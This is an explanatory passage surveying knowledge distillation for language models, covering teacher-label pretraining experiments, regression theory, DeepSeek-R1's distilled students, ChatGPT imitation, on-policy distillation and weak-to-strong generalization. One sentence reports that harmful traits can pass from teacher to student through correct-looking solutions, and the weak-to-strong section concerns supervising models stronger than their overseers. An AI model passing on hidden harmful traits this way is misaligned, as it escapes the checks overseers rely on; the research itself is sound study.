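Busbridge and colleagues judged their students mainly by loss on the kind of text they had trained on. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, evaluated theirs more broadly. Their student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages. They paired it with 24 teachers, covering four sizes (0.7 to 8 billion parameters) and six amounts of training text (10 to 300 billion tokens). For each teacher, they tried six mixing weights between 0.2 and 1.

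They report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so a cut of 1% in perplexity is a drop of about 0.01 in loss. The student's perplexity with ordinary training was 12.2. These are the improvements over ordinary training for eight of the teachers, each with its best mixing weight:

| Teacher's parameters and tokens | Teacher's perplexity | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Benchmark accuracy |
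|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion, 30 billion | 16.3 | −1.2% | −0.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.7 billion, 100 billion | 13.7 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion | 12.1 | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion, 80 billion | 9.6 | 3.6% | 7.7% | 3.6% |
| 8 billion, 30 billion | 10.0 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 8 billion, 100 billion | 8.1 | 4.2% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
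| 8 billion, 300 billion | 6.8 | 4.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

The third teacher has the same design and amount of training as the student and differs only in its random seed. It still improved the student on all three measures. Some weaker teachers, such as the one in the second row, did too.

The student got 40.1% of the benchmark questions right with ordinary training, so a relative improvement of 1.3% is about half a percentage point. Lu and Liu also chose each mixing weight by the score they then reported, and the best of six noisy scores tends to be too high. The first teacher made the student worse at predicting both kinds of text, so the student's benchmark gain with that teacher is probably luck.

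The same goes for some of the reversals. With 300 billion tokens of training, the teacher of the student's own size beat the largest one by 4.3% to 2.8% on benchmarks. When Lu and Liu used one mixing weight for all three measures, the figures were 3.2% and 2.8%. On unfamiliar text, the largest teacher's figure fell from 8.9% to 7.2% as its own training went from 100 to 300 billion tokens. This decline is more convincing because perplexity is a steadier measure. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which deals with a later stage of training, compares this levelling-off to a limit it finds on how strong a teacher a student can use.

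On familiar text there was hardly any reversal, and the gains never exceeded 4.3%. On unfamiliar text the gains were about twice as large, but they varied widely across the 11 collections, which range from news and court judgments to computer code. With a teacher of 0.7 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, the student's perplexity fell by 6.8% on one collection of code and 3.3% on mathematics, but by only 0.5% on general web pages, and it rose slightly on news. Some of the apparent broad generalisation is therefore a gain on code and mathematics, which are less common in educational web pages.

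On familiar text, Lu and Liu's results supported Busbridge and colleagues' finding that only the teacher's loss matters. When the teacher's labels had a high weight, the gains from all four sizes of teacher fell on nearly the same curve. On unfamiliar text, however, a smaller teacher helped more than a larger one with the same loss. Lu and Liu suggest that this is because the smaller teacher had been trained on more text to reach that loss. The gains also depend on what is measured. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports uneven gains at a later stage of pretraining.

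### Whether to mix in the text's own labels

Busbridge and colleagues recommend using only the teacher's labels, because the student's loss was nearly the same at all mixing weights above 0.5. Lu and Liu, however, found that some mixture was almost always better.

The two papers differ less in their measurements than in their advice. Busbridge and colleagues also found that a lower weight helped when the teacher was particularly weak, and Lu and Liu tested many more weak teachers. In Lu and Liu's tests, training only on labels from a teacher that was the student's twin made the student 5.9% worse on familiar text. The Apple formula predicts a loss of about 3% for a student of that size. When students learned only from the teacher's labels, every teacher with a perplexity above 10.3 did harm, and every teacher at or below 10.3 helped. Among the largest teachers trained on at least 50 billion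 tokens, choosing the best weight added at most 0.9 points on familiar text. The best weight couldn't do worse than the teacher's labels alone, because the six weights tested included 1, which uses only those labels.

The papers' claims about weak teachers are compatible for the same reason. A teacher weaker than the student harms it when the student trains only on the teacher's labels, but can help when those labels are given a weight of 0.2 in the loss alongside the true labels.

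To see what mixing protects against, Lu and Liu sorted tokens by whether the right one was among the top ten guesses of the teacher and of the ordinary model:

| Right token in the top ten of | Share of tokens | Change in student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Both | about 68% | about 0% |
| Teacher only | 2–5% | 30–40% better |
| Ordinary model only | 2–4% | 55–65% worse |
| Neither | about 23% | about 10% better |

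They conclude that the student learns from the teacher but also picks up its errors, and that the text's own labels limit the second effect. The table probably exaggerates both effects. Its third row selects tokens on which the ordinary model did well, partly by chance, so a second ordinary model trained with a different seed would also look worse than the first on those tokens. The same selection bias would make the second model look better in the second row.

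Other researchers vary the teacher's weight during training. *ALRA* (2026) describes a 2025 schedule in which this weight rises over the first 10% of training, stays at its maximum, and falls in the last 1%. It also describes a method that uses the true token to correct the teacher's scores wherever the two conflict. Busbridge and colleagues suggest starting with a teacher and switching to ordinary training later, which would fit their finding that the advantage of using a teacher runs out.

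### The same destination by a shorter route

In *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi explain how a teacher could speed up learning without improving the final result. Their main model covers linear regression, logistic regression and similar methods, trained one example at a time.

Suppose the outcome is $2a + b$ plus random noise, where $a$ and $b$ are independent with a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 4. The teacher receives both inputs and has learned the relationship perfectly. The student receives only $a$, so its best prediction is $2a$. It learns this whether it trains on the true labels or the teacher's, because the teacher's labels are the true ones with the noise averaged out.

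It gets there at different speeds. A true label differs from the best student's prediction by $b$ plus the noise, which has a variance of 5. The teacher's label, $2a + b$, differs from it only by $b$, with a variance of 1. After $t$ examples, the expected squared error in the student's weight is about $5/t$ with true labels and $1/t$ with the teacher's, so ordinary training needs five times as many examples. In general, if $C$ and $C'$ measure the randomness of the training steps with true and teacher labels, $x$ is everything the teacher sees and $v$ is the part the student sees, then

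$$C = C' + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x)\, v v^{\top}\big].$$

The gain is proportional to the variance of the labels, so it disappears if each input has only one possible label. Menon and colleagues' argument is also about removing this variance, but from the estimate of the loss on a given sample. The two arguments differ little when a model is trained on each page only once, because fewer training steps then also mean less text.

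The second model has no label noise. The student learns the most important pattern in a large table of numbers, and the teacher supplies a simplified table with the minor patterns removed. Again, the student reaches the same answer with or without the teacher, but it does so sooner with the teacher if the table is large enough and the minor patterns add up to a lot.

For language, uncertainty about the next token takes the place of label variance. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi divided web text by how unpredictable it was to a medium-sized GPT-2 and trained small GPT-2 students on each part. Students with a teacher reached a given loss in fewer steps than those without one on every part, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable text. Lu and Liu's token counts fit this well. At each teacher's best weight, perplexity improved by 4% to 12% on the tokens that the ordinary model found hardest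 and by at most about 1% on the easiest.

The regression theorems need strong assumptions. The teacher must give the exact average outcome for every input (or, for a fixed data set, be the best fit to it), the student must use only the teacher's labels, and there must be a single best student that training is sure to find. The results also describe the student after a very large number of training steps.

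### What an imperfect teacher changes

Dropping the first assumption accounts for much of what the pretraining experiments found. Suppose the teacher in the example multiplies $a$ by 1.9 instead of 2. A student that uses only its labels will settle on 1.9, and its squared error can't fall below 0.01. If the teacher's labels have a mixing weight of $w$, the expected squared error is about

$$(0.1w)^2 + \frac{1 + 4(1-w)^2}{t}.$$

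| Examples | True labels only | Teacher's labels only | Best mixture | Best weight on teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.125 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0075 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.00125 | 0.01025 | 0.00116 | 0.09 |

With 40 examples, even a flawed teacher's labels are far better than the noisy true labels, and mixing the two adds almost nothing. At 400, they are equally good, and a mixture beats either alone. At 4,000, the teacher's labels alone are eight times worse than the true ones, though giving them a small weight in a mixture still helps slightly. A better teacher would raise all of these thresholds. These results match Busbridge and colleagues' finding that teacher labels lose their advantage with enough text, and Lu and Liu's finding that weaker teachers need lower weights.

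Lu and Liu's longest runs suggest that their larger gains on unfamiliar text do not contradict the claim that both kinds of label lead to the same solution. With a mixing weight of 0.2, the student's twin cut perplexity on familiar text by 1.0% when both models trained on 50 billion tokens but by only 0.2% when both trained on 300 billion, as expected if the two methods were heading for the same loss. On unfamiliar text, the gain barely changed, from 3.0% to 2.8%.

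The theorems assume that all the data come from one source, so they don't cover unfamiliar text. They also assume a single best student, whereas two large networks can predict web pages equally well but predict computer code differently. Lu and Liu have therefore found a lasting benefit that the theory doesn't explain, though they haven't refuted the theory. The capacity gap is harder to reconcile with it, because in the regression model a perfect teacher is ideal for every student, however small, and nothing would make a stronger teacher worse than a weaker one.

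### When the text runs out

The condition "given enough text" matters because a developer may have only a limited collection in a language or specialist field. Training on it repeatedly leads to overfitting, and the repeated true labels are then less useful than new ones. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) finds that in this case a model can beat the best-regularised ordinary pretraining by learning from a teacher of the same kind. The student learned from text the teacher generated, rather than from the teacher's probabilities for existing text.

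An ensemble also learns more from a fixed collection of text than one model does, but using it means running every member. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites 2025 work in which a single student achieved most of the ensemble's improvement after learning from one model that had been trained on the text several times.

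## Language models trained on a teacher's answers

After pretraining, developers train language models to answer questions and follow instructions. In pretraining, the text supplies its own labels because the model learns to predict the next token, but most prompts come without an answer. A teacher can generate the missing answers. The prompts are then the unlabelled inputs, and each label is a whole answer, sometimes thousands of tokens long.

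### Translations as labels

In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) did this for translation. A translation model gives probabilities for the next word, so a student can learn the teacher's probabilities at each position of a human translation. Kim and Rush also wanted the student to learn the teacher's probabilities for complete translations, but there are far too many to list. They therefore trained the student on only the teacher's best translation of each sentence, used as a hard label. They found it by beam search, which extends several promising partial translations at once.

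All the models below learned from the same 4 million English sentences. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Greedy decoding takes the most likely word at each step.

| Model and training labels | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (221 million parameters), human translations | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Student (84 million), human translations | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
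| Student, human translations and teacher's word probabilities | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 |
| Student, teacher's translations | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 |

The training data contained no new sentences, so the gain had to come from the labels. The last student was much worse at predicting human translations, as measured by perplexity, but its own translations were better. It gave its preferred translation an average probability of 16.9%, compared with 0.9% for the directly trained student. In pretraining, concentrating probability like this counts as overconfidence. But a translator needs only one good translation, and a small model does better if it learns one well than if it spreads its capacity over all the ways people might phrase a sentence. The student also no longer needs beam search, so it translates about ten times as fast as the teacher.

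The method suits models that output all the words of a translation at once. If half the human translators write "die Sitzung fällt aus" and half "das Treffen ist abgesagt", such a model may mix the two. By 2019 almost everyone who built these models trained them on a teacher's translations, according to *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019).

### DeepSeek-R1's students

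*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to long written reasoning. The company DeepSeek first trained a large model, R1, by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and training reinforces those that reach the right answer. It then trained six smaller models on 804,745 examples (about 4.3 billion tokens), three-quarters of them mathematics or code.

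An intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each reasoning prompt, and Guo and colleagues kept only the correct ones. They checked answers by fixed rules or had another model, DeepSeek-V3, compare them with a reference answer. They also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left roughly 600,000 reasoning examples. The rest of the training set covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and came largely from DeepSeek-V3's training data.

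The filter makes the labels more accurate than the teacher. Suppose a teacher solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, and writes four answers to each. On average, 45% of its answers are wrong, and the filter removes them all. The student gets an average of 3.6 answers to the easy problem and 0.8 to the hard one, and 41% of the time it gets none to the hard one. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) criticises such recipes for concentrating on filtering rules while covering too little of what the teacher might write. The filter also needs reference answers, so these prompts are not really unlabelled, and a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

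The scores below are percentages of problems solved. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH-500 contains easier mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
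| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, final version | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The reasoning apparently came from the version of R1 that scored 74.0% on AIME, so the 32B student almost matched its actual teacher.

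Of the methods here, reinforcement learning is the closest to training on the original labels, because it uses the reference answers directly. Guo and colleagues ran it on the 32B model for more than 10,000 steps, but the student still outperformed the resulting model on all four tests, by almost 26 points on AIME. This is probably because a model can reinforce only solutions it finds. R1's training used 16 attempts per question and compared each with the group's average. If a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, all 16 attempts fail 98% of the time. Every attempt then equals the average, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem, whereas it could learn from a teacher's solution immediately.

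The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, a 671-billion-parameter model that was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is the economical way to improve small models, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require larger models and more reinforcement learning. They did not apply reinforcement learning to the students after distillation, although they expected it to help considerably.

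### Students that copied style

Two years earlier, a similar experiment had produced poor results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Their main dataset combined conversations users had posted online, a public set of ChatGPT's answers, and exchanges with chatbots on Discord.

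Crowd workers who compared answers without knowing which model had written them rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than the base models they were built from, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger base model helped, but training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't.

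The students had mostly learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT matched 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, a student gave an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors. Learning ChatGPT's style also had a benefit, because the students wrote less toxic text.

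A narrower collection gave better results. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. These are the students' scores on that test, on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training on ChatGPT's answers | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

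Training on 6,000 answers probably taught the models to give short answers from what they already knew, and is unlikely to have taught them many of the facts in the test. The drop after training on conversations may also be partly due to format, because the test requires an exact match and a chatty answer can fail it.

### Why R1's students did better

Both studies found that students improve on the kind of task they train on. R1's students trained mostly on mathematics and code and were tested on mathematics, science and code. Gudibande and colleagues' broad collection covered many subjects but had little on any one of them. It was also small, with at most 150 million tokens, about 1/29 the size of R1's data.

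It also helps if the teacher's answers can be checked. Nobody had checked whether ChatGPT's answers to the public's questions were true, whereas R1's correct solutions also showed each step. A student that learns a method for solving equations can use it on new ones, but learning who directed one film doesn't help it name the director of another. If the teacher knows a fact and the student doesn't, training on the teacher's confident answer may teach the student to guess. Gudibande and colleagues raise this possibility as a reason to avoid imitating stronger models.

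How good a student can become depends heavily on its base model. R1's 14-billion-parameter Qwen student equalled the 70-billion-parameter Llama student on AIME, probably because Qwen's pretraining had prepared it better for mathematics. The larger Llama student scored six points higher on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge.

Neither study varied all these factors separately, so their relative importance is unclear. But Gudibande and colleagues said closing the gap to ChatGPT would take either far more imitation data or better base models, and R1's students had both. Their pessimism about coding and problem solving no longer holds, though their finding about facts has held up better. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* reports the same pattern in its title.

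Small students can still have trouble with a strong teacher's long reasoning. *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (2026) therefore cuts each teacher solution to the shortest opening from which the student can finish the problem. Cloud and colleagues found that harmful traits can pass to a student through correct solutions, so checking the final answer does not remove everything unwanted.

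### Continuing one's own text

A student trained on a teacher's answers learns to predict the next token after text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a kind of text it wasn't trained on, which makes another mistake more likely. The transfer set therefore differs from actual use even if the prompts are the same.

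If the student goes wrong at one token in 10,000 and can't recover, the expected number of tokens from the first mistake to the end of a $T$-token answer is roughly $T^2/20{,}000$. That is about 48 tokens for an answer of 1,000 and 187 for one of 2,000, so doubling the length almost quadruples that number. A student that recovers within ten tokens would lose about one token in the shorter answer and two in the longer. But the teacher's text contains few examples of recovering from the kind of mistake the student makes.

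Researchers in robotics already knew this problem, and their remedy was to let the learner act and have an expert label the situations it got into. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, adapted this to text:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer and gives its probabilities for the next token at every position.
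3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new answers.

The loss for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ written by the student is

$$L = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}),\; p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, $y_{<n}$ is the answer up to that point, and $D$ measures the difference. The usual Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises the student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher might write. Its reverse, with the two models swapped, penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not. The reverse often gives better answers with less variety, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the task.

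The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had 77 to 800 million. On average, the students improved 2.1 times as much as with earlier distillation methods on summarising, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

### Scoring each token

The simplest version looks only at the token the student actually wrote, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the most common. The penalty is the logarithm of the student's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the teacher's. Suppose the problem is 4 + 3 × 5, and the student begins by adding 4 and 3. The probabilities here are invented:

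| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add" | 0.60 | 0.01 | 4.09 |
| "7" | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| "35" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the word that started the mistake, and the wrong final answer receives almost none because it follows from what came before. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows the same pattern in a real example, where a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. Reinforcement learning would have marked the whole answer wrong without showing where the mistake was.

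This makes on-policy training much cheaper than reinforcement learning. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two phases for its small models. They first train on answers written by larger Qwen3 models, then write their own and learn to match a larger model's logits. Thinking Machines reprint its comparison:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Graphics-card hours |
|---|---|---|---|
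| Teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The hours cover only the last stage, and the teacher already existed.

Thinking Machines got a similar result. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 answers from another model, which brought it to 60% on AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. They extrapolated that reaching 70% with more of the teacher's answers would have taken 2 million prompts, and they estimate that this would have used 9 to 30 times as much computation. The lower figure excludes the computation needed to generate those answers. The teacher that scored the student's text was a finished model of the same size, so the experiment did not compress a larger model into a smaller one.

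In 2026 the method also beat reinforcement learning on much smaller models. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* used a variant of it to teach a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model's AIME score rose from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates. Reinforcement learning reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. R1's smallest student, which was slightly smaller and started from an older Qwen model, had scored 28.9%.

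### When the teacher's scores mislead

On-policy distillation moves part of the mismatch to the teacher, which has to score text it would never have written. If the student's reasoning is confused enough, the teacher's next-token probabilities may give little information about how to get back to a correct answer. In the same 2026 experiments, the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter student trained with the ordinary method rose on a set of logic puzzles, then collapsed midway through training and never reached its teacher's 64.5%. The variant avoided the collapse and ended above the teacher's score. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues say in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it remains unclear when the teacher's token-by-token scores help and when they harm.

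*Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) tries a compromise in which a blend of teacher and student writes the text. The blend ranges from 0, where the student writes alone, to 1, where the teacher does. Intermediate values are meant to produce text that is good enough to learn from but still close to what the student would write.

The student also can't learn from tokens it never writes. A model that has never seen a company's internal documents assigns almost no probability to their contents, so it rarely writes a correct statement for the teacher to reward. Thinking Machines therefore trains the student on the documents first. Qwen3's first phase serves a similar purpose for reasoning.

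### Combining specialists

Many developers now use on-policy distillation to combine several models of the same size. They train a separate specialist for each subject, and each specialist scores the student's answers in that subject. *Motif 3* (2026) describes using seven specialists and no reward for correct answers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using twelve, and cites similar recipes from DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi.

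In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), one student kept 97.0% of the average improvement of six specialists, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. The student started from a merger of the specialists' weights and trained mostly on questions that the specialists could answer but it could not. Such students have an easier task than most others described here because they share a design and a starting point with their teachers. Training on their own text may also matter less. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on the teachers' text worked just as well, and merging the weights alone gave most of the gain.

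### Weaker teachers

R1's students learned from a much stronger model. OpenAI researchers studied the opposite case because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. In Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a small language model stands in for the human supervisor. They trained it on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels. They then trained the same large model on true labels to find its ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

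$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. The experiment is about tasks for which reliable labels don't exist, since anyone who had the teacher's true labels would train the large model on them.

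Students almost always beat their teachers, but the margin varied widely. On 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the smallest teachers were almost useless, and for a given teacher, larger students recovered less. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap. That task is the closest of the three to real supervision of AI systems, since developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

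The language questions may have been easy because the student could already answer them. On many of them, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as with full training on true labels, so the weak labels mainly had to show which task was meant. Burns and colleagues warn that the models' pretraining text contained examples of people doing such tasks. It would contain no examples of abilities beyond any human's, so those abilities might be harder to bring out.

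The students also copied the teacher's mistakes. Their agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must make the same error at least 10% of the time. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass over the data, as it began to fit the teacher's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 points of the gap on the language questions, but finding that peak requires true labels.

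Burns and colleagues' most effective remedy was an extra term in the loss that strengthens the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradict the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made smaller students slightly worse. Using a series of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, improved results for chess but not for predicting preferences. Lu and Liu found that weaker teachers can help in pretraining too, though their students also had the text's own labels.

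Later theory specifies conditions under which a student must improve on its teacher. For squared error, the argument is a form of Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose the predictions a student can make form a convex set, meaning that it can also make any average of two of them, and that the set includes the truth. Training selects the point in the set closest to the teacher's predictions, and then

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement}.$$

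If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student's disagreement with the teacher is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for models that output probabilities. It also finds that a poor or badly calibrated teacher limits the student, and that training too long on weak labels harms the student, much as in OpenAI's experiments. Real networks may not meet the conditions for these results, as Lang and colleagues found with the positive film reviews in their test.

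How much a student improves on its teacher varies even in simple models. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses networks in which only the last layer is trained. Under some conditions the student's error is about the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 produces a student with an error of roughly 0.01. In other cases the student improves less or not at all.
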